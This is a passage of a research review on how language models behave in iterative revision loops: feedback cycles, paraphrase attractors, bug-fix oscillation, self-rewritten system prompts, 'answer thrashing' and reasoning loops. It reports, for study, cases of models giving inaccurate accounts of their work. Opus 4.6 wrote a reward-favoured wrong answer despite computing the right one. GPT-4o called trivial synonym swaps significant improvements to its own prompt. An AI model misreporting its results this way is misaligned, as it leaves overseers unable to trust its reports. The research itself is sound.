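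*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for cycles. The researchers gave 19 models writing tasks with conditions that a program can check, such as an exact word count, required words in certain positions, or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every condition the text still failed to meet. The models could revise up to eight times in each of 27,360 runs, and the researchers compared the complete texts character by character.

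Failed runs usually ended in repeated drafts. The researchers counted a run as ending at a fixed point if its last three drafts were identical, and as ending in a cycle if it finished with the same block of two to four drafts twice in a row.

| Type of task | Failed runs | Ended at a fixed point | Ended in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Required words | 4,805 | 48.9% | 8.7% |
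| Combined conditions | 2,093 | 71.2% | 8.3% |

About 1,300 runs, roughly 5 per cent of the total, ended in a cycle. Revision loops can therefore cycle even when the feedback is accurate and complete, although eight revisions are too few to show that a cycle would continue indefinitely. The count leaves out longer cycles and loops that alternate between two ideas in slightly different words.

Jiang and colleagues' tests of single revisions suggest one way a cycle could start. They kept the draft the same and varied how many words the feedback asked the model to add or remove. Some models responded too strongly in one direction and too weakly in the other. Qwen3 32B, for example, sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen it. If a model cuts too much, a draft that was too long becomes too short, and the next request is to lengthen it. Large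 steps similarly kept the man in Damascus from settling, and here too a stable resting point exists, which is a text of the required length.

### Persisting in an error

Fixed points outnumbered cycles in every row of that table, by about four to one for exact length and more than eight to one for the combined conditions. Models most often failed by repeatedly returning the same faulty text, despite having an accurate list of its faults. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged at every request size, from removing 10 words to adding 20.

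When Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same starting text, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was still 43 to 77 percentage points higher than those of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, so poor first drafts don't explain the gap. The strongest models on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, met all the conditions in 99.8 and 99.0 per cent of runs respectively, while the weakest did so in 17.4 per cent.

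Among runs that were still failing after four revisions, those in which every draft so far had been a repeat had about one-twentieth the odds of later success of those with no repeats, after the researchers adjusted for the size of the remaining error and other differences. To test whether seeing earlier attempts kept the models repeating themselves, the researchers took 203 repeating runs on the exact-length tasks and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new text in the next round 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B did so 49 points more often. But their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, respectively, and in some other combinations of model and task, deleting the history made the model less likely to escape the repetition.

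Feedback on the substance of an answer can also fail. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (2025), found that models can keep giving wrong answers even when the critique comes from a system with access to the correct answer.

Without such help, a model has to find its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) divides this task into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that finding the error is often the hard part. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded each response against a checklist of about ten items. Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer.

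When the models had to decide for themselves what to fix, they barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, reaching 31.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the prompt listed the checklist items that the response had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4 per cent. This contrast overstates the value of ordinary criticism, because a checklist item can reveal part of the answer and few users could write such a list. But it does show that these models could fix most of the problems once they knew what to fix.

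Models may also miss mistakes in their own output that they would correct in someone else's text, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a blind spot. The average blind-spot rate across 14 models was 64.5 per cent, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3 per cent. The paper attributes the blind spot to training examples written by people, which mostly show error-free answers and seldom show anyone catching a mistake partway through.

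A few words in the prompt affect both failures, but the two call for opposite remedies. "Wait" helps a model that has just made a mistake, but "Are you sure?" after a right answer can lead it to a wrong one. A developer who adds either prompt has to measure how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, since a prompt that lowers one rate may also lower the other, as brief training did with Llama 3.1 8B.

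## Repeated rewriting of texts and of a model's own instructions

A loop that polishes prose has no clear point at which to stop, unlike one that solves an arithmetic problem or works to an exact word count. A model that rewrites its own instructions has to set its own standard for what counts as better. Researchers have found that some of these loops stop changing the text, some alternate between versions, and some keep producing new text for as long as they run.

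### Abstracts that come to rest

The clearest case of revisions settling down is Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts ten times each. They measured each revision by its edit distance, the share of the text that changed. Replacing "begin" with "start" in "We begin with a prologue." changes 5 of 25 characters, a distance of 0.2. The same replacement in an abstract of 1,500 characters gives a distance of about 0.003. They counted two very small revisions in a row as an approximate fixed point.

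| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an approximate fixed point | 50 of 50, after 2.4 rounds on average | 50 of 50, after 1.4 rounds |
| Came back unchanged at least once | 47 of 50, after 4.7 rounds | 50 of 50, after 2.6 rounds |
| Came back unchanged in the last round | 28 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Average edit distance in the last round | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

If a deterministic loop returns a text unchanged once, it must return it unchanged in every later round. Yet at temperature 0, four abstracts changed in the last round after coming back unchanged in an earlier one. The service must therefore have returned different outputs for the same input, so even these exact fixed points were not completely stable.

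At the default temperature, the average edit distance closely followed the curve

0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second, and so on. The first term shrinks to about 40 per cent of its previous size each round, and the second is a floor that never shrinks. The curve gives edits of 6.6, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.1 per cent in the first four rounds. The floor is an average over abstracts that had stopped changing and abstracts that hadn't. In the last round, 28 abstracts stayed the same and the other 22 changed by about 1.25 per cent each. A close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and only ten averages to match. Wu and colleagues saw no sign of persistent oscillation, but small edits that never stop could include a comma that one round adds and the next removes.

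The prompt did much to make the loop settle. It told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, keep any sentence that was already optimal, and avoid swapping synonyms. Those rules leave few improvements to make in a short abstract. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 also settled at temperature 0, after 3.0 rounds on average, so the result doesn't depend on abstracts that people may already have polished with a language model. It may still not extend to stories, long documents or code.

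The evidence that the abstracts improved comes from ten of the temperature-0 runs, which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored from 1 to 5. The average score for clarity rose from 4.0 to 4.7 after one revision and to 5.0 after ten, and for scientific style it rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and then 5.0. Gemini gave every version full marks for technical fidelity, so its scores can't reveal a gradual loss of meaning. No human expert checked the abstracts.

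### Paraphrases that alternate

Paraphrasing produces a different pattern. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* tested eight models by having each paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The researchers scored each run as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before, so a higher score means a closer resemblance. GPT-4o scored 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

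A text at a fixed point would score 1 on this measure, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle. The researchers therefore compared every pair of versions and found that odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones. In one run by GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The cycle is approximate, because the ninth version adds the word "simple".

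The task itself explains much of this. A paraphrase has to differ from the text it paraphrases, so returning the text unchanged is a failure. If a model strongly prefers two wordings, each is the natural paraphrase of the other. In a variant where each new version had to differ from the last two, the cycle had three steps. The models also became more predictable over successive rounds. At first, the original sentence was hard to reconstruct from its paraphrase, but after several rounds a model could recover the previous version almost as easily as it had produced the current one.

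These cycles persisted when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5, picked one of four prompts at random each round, or alternated between four models. A prompt that asked for more varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67, but the texts still alternated.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found exact cycles too. When Qwen2.5 7B always took its most likely token, it changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back again. With random sampling, exact repetition was much less regular. GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 sentences 500 times each at a temperature of 0.7, and 66 to 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the type of text, still produced new sentences in the last 50 rounds.

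The two findings are compatible because a run can alternate between two families of similar sentences while each new sentence differs slightly from all the earlier ones. The first study also drew ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which removed much of the randomness that Geng and colleagues left in.

In a paraphrasing cycle, the text keeps changing because the instruction always rules out the current wording. This resembles decision instability, but if the instruction asked only for a wording that differed from the original sentence, the model could keep its first paraphrase indefinitely.

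### Revising without new information

A model asked to improve an answer can still leave the text unchanged. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 144 ten-round sequences on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In each round, the model saw its previous output and tried to improve or correct it without adding new information. Half the sequences also included one outside check in the third round, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

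Without the check, the average edit distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. Claude 3 Haiku's edits shrank most, from 0.143 to 0.023, and Gemini's least, from 0.265 to 0.167. As the edits shrank, accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, the average edit was 28 per cent larger in round 4 than in round 2.

The measurements support a weaker claim than DeVilling's conclusion that self-critique without outside evidence approaches a standstill and that this is a structural limit of such models. An average edit of 0.087 is larger than GPT-5.5's first revision of an abstract, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's criterion for a plateau, an average below 0.05 over three rounds. The rebound after the check shows that the model rewrote more, which new material in the prompt could cause whether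 or not the answer improved. o3-mini's gain from checking itself also suggests that a model can sometimes find a mistake by working through a problem again.

Small edits can also undo each other. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B search repeatedly for bugs in C++ programs written for programming contests. The models saw the current code but no record of earlier edits. In one version of the loop, they rewrote the whole file each round. In the other, they fixed only the most important bug and could answer "None".

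When Gemini revised correct programs at temperature 0, its error-introduction rate was 29 per cent with single fixes and 17 per cent with whole-file rewrites. Its correction rates in the same runs were 6 and 4 per cent respectively. Cycles were more common with single fixes, perhaps because a whole-file rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one.

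In one of these cycles, Gemini changed the length of a piece of text from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round, giving opposite reasons for the two edits. The reversal resembles that of the man in Damascus, who finds fault with whichever city he has chosen, except that each written reason supported the version Gemini was removing. The right formula depends on the rest of the program, which hadn't changed. Wang-Lin and colleagues found further evidence that a general readiness to see bugs drives the edits. They identified a direction in Qwen's internal activations that separates code it judges faulty from code it judges sound. When they shifted the activations away from the "faulty" end, Qwen stopped editing, leaving every working program intact and every broken one unrepaired.

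### Models that write their own instructions

In the loops described so far, the model doing the revising stayed the same. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied a loop that also changes the reviser. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each run started with an empty prompt, and in each round the model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and wrote an evaluation. It then either adopted the draft and left a message for the next round, or declared convergence, which ended the run. Runs were usually limited to 20 adopted prompts.

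Stroganov ran each model three times in each of three modes, for 54 runs in all. In freedom mode, the model had no assigned goal. In happiness mode, its task was to create a happier version of itself. In improvement mode, its task was to create a better version, and it decided what "better" meant. The instructions in all three modes said that stopping was acceptable.

| Runs that declared convergence | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
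|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the mode. That fits the Claude models and GPT-4o, which were at the two extremes. But the mode mattered a great deal for the three models in between, which declared convergence in 8 of 9 freedom runs, 3 of 9 happiness runs and 1 of 9 improvement runs.

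The runs that didn't stop continued in different ways. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to 101 prompts, and the model still didn't declare convergence. The prompts stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words while the vocabulary kept changing. In the fiftieth, GPT-4o kept the previous prompt's eight-section structure, changed labels such as "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 added items to a list of values, sometimes one phrase at a time. In happiness mode, GPT-5.1 kept writing that it was allowed to feel content, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800.

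Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a cycle. In one happiness run it named itself the Weaver, then rejected that identity because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. It later described the Gardener's duties as a burden. The Gardener, or a similar identity, appeared at levels 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver at 10, 14 and 19. Adopting each identity seemed to give Gemini a reason to leave it, as in an unstable decision. But the task required something happier every round, so finding fault with the current identity was an obvious way to comply. The wording also changed almost completely each time, and the identities didn't recur in a fixed order.

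### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov ran an audit to test whether the prompts adopted in improvement mode made any difference. For each sampled change, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, working under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed. The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro, which Google no longer offered.

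| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first prompt, which the audit compared with no prompt. The audit made only six comparisons of their later changes. Two favoured the new prompt, two favoured the old one, and two depended on order. Across all five models, the first prompt beat no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5. GPT-5.1's long prompts often led to wordier, less concrete answers, and the model never detected the decline.

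GPT-4o's row has two possible explanations. Its changes may have had no effect on its answers, which would fit the synonym-swapping. Or GPT-4o may always favour the same position when judging, which would also produce 20 verdicts that depend on order, even if the answers differed in quality. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because GPT-4o was the only judge of its own answers. A different judge, or a few pairs in which one answer is obviously better, could help distinguish them.

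The models' own tests had no comparable safeguard. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' evaluations, reasons for adopting a prompt and declarations of convergence in improvement mode, and found no mention that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to check whether one was.

### What happened to the stated values

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. No model made deception or gaining power its goal. The wording was less stable. Stroganov tracked groups of words associated with honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared between one prompt and the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to lose these words by shortening its prompt, and one of its happiness runs ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance.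 Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini repeatedly added and dropped these words.

Stability of this kind is weak evidence that values survive self-modification. The loop changed only the prompt, so the same trained model wrote each new version. Stroganov also asked five of the models directly about their values, outside the loop, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. The prompts therefore seem mostly to reflect what the models had already learned in training. He didn't test whether a model's behavior still matched its stated values after many rounds.

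### What a declaration of convergence shows

A declaration of convergence doesn't establish a fixed point, because it ends the loop before another round can test it. Nobody asked a fresh copy of Claude, working under the final prompt, whether it would also stop. Text can start changing again even after a round that leaves it unchanged, as many of GPT-5.5's abstracts did. A declaration therefore gives a developer useful evidence that the model was willing to stop at that moment, but not that it had reached a fixed point.

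Opus may have been willing to stop revising because of what its tests showed. It rejected 72 per cent of its drafts, whereas GPT-4o rejected under 4 per cent, and it often explained that it had found no evidence of a remaining problem. It may also have had a trained preference for restraint that would have made it stop whatever the tests showed. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never gave the models a prompt with a known fault to see whether they would keep revising.

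The difference between the models is too large to be luck. If a model has the same chance of declaring convergence in every run, and that chance is below about 72 per cent, it would declare convergence in all nine runs less than one time in twenty. A model with a chance above about 43 per cent would declare convergence in at most one of nine runs equally rarely. A single cell of the table is much weaker evidence, because a model with only a 37 per cent chance would still declare convergence in all three runs about one time in twenty.

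A model that didn't stop during a run might have stopped later. In one happiness run, Grok-4 declared convergence at level 20, the last one allowed, so the run would have counted as a failure if the limit had been 19. A technical limit ended Grok-4's improvement runs at levels 18 and 19. Only the GPT-4o run that reached 101 prompts shows what happens much later.

The experiment also cannot establish why one model stops and another continues. Providers may add hidden instructions or safety layers, so the "empty" starting prompt may not have been empty, and the difference could come from the service as much as from the trained model. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper. Readers can check the counts against the logs he has published, but the choice of what to emphasise is harder to check.

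### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, including how they treated a text that needed no further change.

| Study | Task in each round | Was leaving the text alone an option? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Improve an abstract | Yes, for each sentence | Rest within a few rounds |
| *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* | Paraphrase | No | Approximate two-step cycle |
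| DeVilling | Improve or correct an answer | Not mentioned | Smaller edits that often continue |
| Wang-Lin and colleagues, single fixes | Fix the most important bug | Yes | Rest or a cycle, often after damage |
| Stroganov | Rewrite a system prompt | Yes, by ending the run | Depends on the model and the mode |

Temperature affects how exactly a loop repeats itself. At temperature 0 the loop soon returns to an earlier text, while random sampling keeps adding small variations. A loop at low temperature can still end either at a fixed point or in a cycle. GPT-5.5's abstracts stopped changing at temperature 0, but Qwen's sentence about the prologue alternated between versions without any random sampling.

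The instruction has more influence on that outcome. Tacheny found that a prompt's wording could make a loop's texts converge on similar meanings or move steadily away from them. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a similar result when a model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. Under some prompts, the code alternated between a few variants. Asking for something better or happier also kept three of the models in Stroganov's runs going much longer than giving them no goal did.

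Allowing a model to stop revising doesn't ensure that it will. Stroganov's instructions always allowed stopping, but GPT-4o almost never stopped. Gemini could answer "None" and still damaged working programs. Memory may also matter. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that the experimenter decides whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it. A model that sees only the current code can't notice that it is about to undo its last edit. However, Gemini read a message from its predecessor in every round and used it as material for the next criticism.

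With the bare request "Please polish the following text", GPT-4o-mini fell into an approximate two-step cycle, scoring 0.86 on the paraphrasing study's measure. GPT-5.5, which had detailed instructions to leave good sentences alone, eventually stopped changing the text. Either the instructions or the newer model could explain the difference. Running GPT-5.5 on the same abstracts with the bare request would help separate their effects.

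## Oscillation within a single train of reasoning

A reasoning model can also alternate between answers before it gives one. Nobody asks it to reconsider, so the cause must be in the problem, the text it has already written, or the model itself. The clearest published example comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reproduces its reasoning on a geometry problem that came down to solving −½S = −12, where S is the area of a triangle. The model repeatedly derived the correct value, 24, but kept stating its answer as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected the answer to 24 and then wrote 48 again. At one point it wrote that a demon was to blame for the error. It finished by deriving 24 once more and giving 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

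The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so writing it earned a higher reward. The model seems to have learned to give that answer while its ordinary arithmetic still produced 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It had also seen thrashing in Opus 4.5, but not in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic tested this explanation by examining the model's internal activity. A feature is a pattern of activity associated with a word or concept, and an attribution graph traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. The graph traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the same statement.

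The "say 48" feature is active before the arithmetic begins, which an arithmetic slip would not explain, so this is good evidence of a memorised answer. However, the evidence comes from a single transcript, and the oracle's descriptions may be wrong. A more direct test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model then writes 24.

On this account, memory supplies 48 and calculation supplies 24, regardless of which number the model has just written. Because the arithmetic question has a fixed answer, settling on 24 gives the model no reason to prefer 48. Jeffrey's distinction between deciding on an act and performing it fits the case better. The model mostly decides on 24 and then writes 48, much as the man in Damascus might decide on Aleppo and end up in Damascus by mistake.

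### Panic, frustration and recovery

Anthropic also found a feature linked to panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, and one linked to frustration that was active in some cases. Neither is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was active in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. The frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on an integral, I, and its algebra kept leading back to I = I.

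The features don't establish that the model felt anything. Anthropic treats the behaviour as possibly relevant to the model's welfare and asked Opus 4.6 about it in interviews. One instance said that "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it" could be a bad experience. This matches the account of two competing processes but only weakly supports it, because the interviewers had shown some instances drafts of the system card.

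Anthropic again reported thrashing in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 per cent of transcripts and was about 70 per cent less frequent than during the training of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01 per cent figure is for Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03 per cent. Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed its task, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer.

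The new cases also changed Anthropic's explanation. Some involved variable names in code, so wrong answer labels could not be the only cause. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card's findings, describes one case in which the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing.

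Anthropic averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples and compared it with patterns for different emotions. The patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "calm" and "content" did the reverse. Since the change came with the first error, the patterns look more like a response to that error than its cause, although they could still help prolong the thrashing.

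Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no heading for answer thrashing. It describes the model's emotional tone in training as neutral to mildly positive, but an overall description could easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

### Reasoning that repeats itself

A more common failure is the repetitive loop, in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes loops that settle early into a repeated output from "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact. Other researchers also use "doom loop" for exact repetition.

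*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured looping on problems from a school mathematics competition. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a small Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of its responses and a larger one in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's responses, looped in 30 per cent, and that larger model in 4 per cent. Models looped more often on harder problems. With no random sampling, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent of its responses to the easiest.

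A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They show how even a sensible teacher can produce a student that loops. Suppose that at some point in a problem the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and goes back to the beginning 30 per cent of the time. The student easily learns to go back but can't tell the correct step from four others, so it gives each of the five a probability of 14 per cent. Going back is now the most likely action, and a student that always takes the most likely action will go back every time it reaches that point.

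The researchers confirmed this with a small model trained to find its way through a branching network. With no random sampling, it reached the goal in 5 per cent of trials, whereas picking one of the five branches at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent. Raising the temperature broke most of the loops but didn't teach the model which branch to take. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model's routes at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

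Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another experiment, the correct behaviour was to pick a branch at random and, if it was a dead end, return and pick again. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but the small differences tended to persist between visits. Without random sampling, it kept choosing the same dead ends and found the goal in 44 per cent of trials, compared with about 99 per cent at higher sampling temperatures. Training it on examples that slightly favoured untried branches ended the repetition.

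In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. They counted repeated digits separately from repeated statements.

| Model | Looped on digits | Looped on statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B before reasoning training | 21% | 2% |
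| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended reasoning | 4% | 0.3% |

Loops of digits occurred in models of every kind, but loops of statements were much more common in reasoning models. Statement loops often began when a model could not solve the problem and kept retrying, with many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal activity and found that the reasoning was already cycling among the same few groups before the wording repeated.

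Although the text keeps growing, the model attends mostly to the beginning and the most recent part, and the recent part is the same in each repetition. In deep loops, the internal activity at matching points became almost identical from one repetition to the next, so the model was effectively in a cycle.

In these loops, each repetition of a sentence makes the model more likely to write it again. The feedback in Death in Damascus works the opposite way, since the man's leaning towards a city makes that city look worse to him. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the self-reinforcement seen in the loops by training a model on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless loop. The model behaved normally at first, but after a few repetitions, the probability of another rose towards 1.

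Capable models can also get stuck without repeating their exact words. When a software tool returned no output, Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to get around the fault and wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Its attempts became more unusual, but none could work. This differs from an unstable choice, in which each option looks good until the agent settles on it.

### Training a model out of its loops

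A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. But a strong penalty also suppresses words the model needs to repeat. In one test in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

Liquid AI instead trains its models to avoid loops. The company's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that a 1.2-billion-parameter model looped on 15.7 per cent of test prompts midway through training. The rate fell to 4.3 per cent after a stage that trained the model to prefer better responses over looping ones, and to 0.36 per cent after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition.

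Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more targeted method, Antidoom. A program collects the model's responses to difficult prompts and looks for passages of at least 60 characters that occur at least four times in a row. It finds the token that starts the first repetition and takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point. Training then makes the alternatives more likely and the original token less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were.

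The training cut the share of responses that looped from 22.9 to 1 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, with no random sampling, and from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent for an early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B. Both models also scored better on other tests. Since the training taught no new mathematics or programming, the loops had probably been stopping the models from reaching answers they were already capable of finding.

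If the training goes too far, it can create new loops. Even after a successful round, other tokens may start to trigger loops, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the procedure. Banning "Wait" would not be enough, because that word began only 2.6 per cent of the loops in LFM2.5-2.6B, compared with 11.4 per cent for "the". A ban could also do harm, since adding "Wait" after a mistake can help a model correct itself.

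### Correct answers abandoned and regained

Reasoning models often keep reasoning long after they have found an answer. According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. Most of that extra reasoning may be harmless, but it gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer.

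Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often a model reaches a correct answer and then ends with a wrong one. They interrupted a small DeepSeek model every 512 tokens as it solved mathematics problems, and found 379 chains of reasoning in which it gave the correct answer at an early checkpoint. From the first such point in each chain, they had the model continue four separate times. On average, 3.6 per cent of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the 379 points, all four kept the correct one.

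The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, only 48 per cent of the new continuations kept the right one, compared with 98 per cent elsewhere. The model seems prone to error on those problems, whereas most correct answers are stable.

To see how often the model regains an answer it has abandoned, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction at 90 of these points. Each one gave a wrong answer and stated that the earlier reasoning contained an error. Only 32 per cent of responses were correct when they asked for an answer immediately afterwards, but when they let the model continue, 93.6 per cent of the continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.4 per cent without the false correction. These figures imply that the model regained at least nine in ten of the answers it had abandoned. It may recover less easily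 from its own mistakes, and the experiment tested only one small model on mathematics.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much higher losses. Their version of Qwen3 reached the correct answer but finished with a wrong one on 22 per cent of a set of science questions and 33 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. InternS1 did so on 20 and 33 per cent, respectively.

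Part of the difference may come from how Caldarella and colleagues looked for correct answers. They asked for an answer once before any reasoning and again after every line of it, and a single correct reply was enough. Qwen3 wrote about 125 lines per science question, so it had many chances to guess correctly without having settled on an answer. Early answers can also depend heavily on how the request is worded, as Mo and colleagues found.

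In Caldarella and colleagues' tests with images, models lost correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should be rarer when there are no options to choose from, so they are unlikely to explain all the losses. Harder problems don't obviously explain the gap between the studies. On one set, Zhou and colleagues' model finished with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time, but it lost an early correct answer in just 3.8 per cent of chains. The two studies used different models, so the reason for the gap remains unclear. Zhou and colleagues' repeated continuations are the better measure of what further reasoning does, because they all start from the same point.

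Accuracy among unfinished chains, another common measure, can fall even when no answer has changed, making long reasoning look harmful. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished chains drops from 75 to 50 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on six models, this effect accounted for every decline in the measure, and the chains that were still running became more accurate on average.

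*Know When to Stop* (2026) compared reasoning chains of similar length and found that those ending in a wrong answer more often recalculated the same numbers and contradicted themselves. This doesn't show that the repetition or contradictions caused the wrong answers, since difficult problems could cause all three.

Caldarella and colleagues studied cases in which a model answered a question about an image correctly, then switched to a wrong answer. They had another model classify the errors, and most were misread images or faulty logic. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks in a picture, then changed its answer to five because it misread one side, not because it had settled on six. If the choice were unratifiable, a model would tend to abandon either answer after settling on it, but Zhou and colleagues' model usually kept the correct answer and abandoned the planted one.

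## Several models revising one another's answers

A model that checks its own work is prone to miss the same kinds of errors in every round, so developers also build loops in which several models revise one another's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known procedure, which has four steps.

1. Each agent, usually a copy of the same model, answers the question on its own.
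2. A program shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The program returns the agents' common answer or, if they still disagree, usually the most frequent one.

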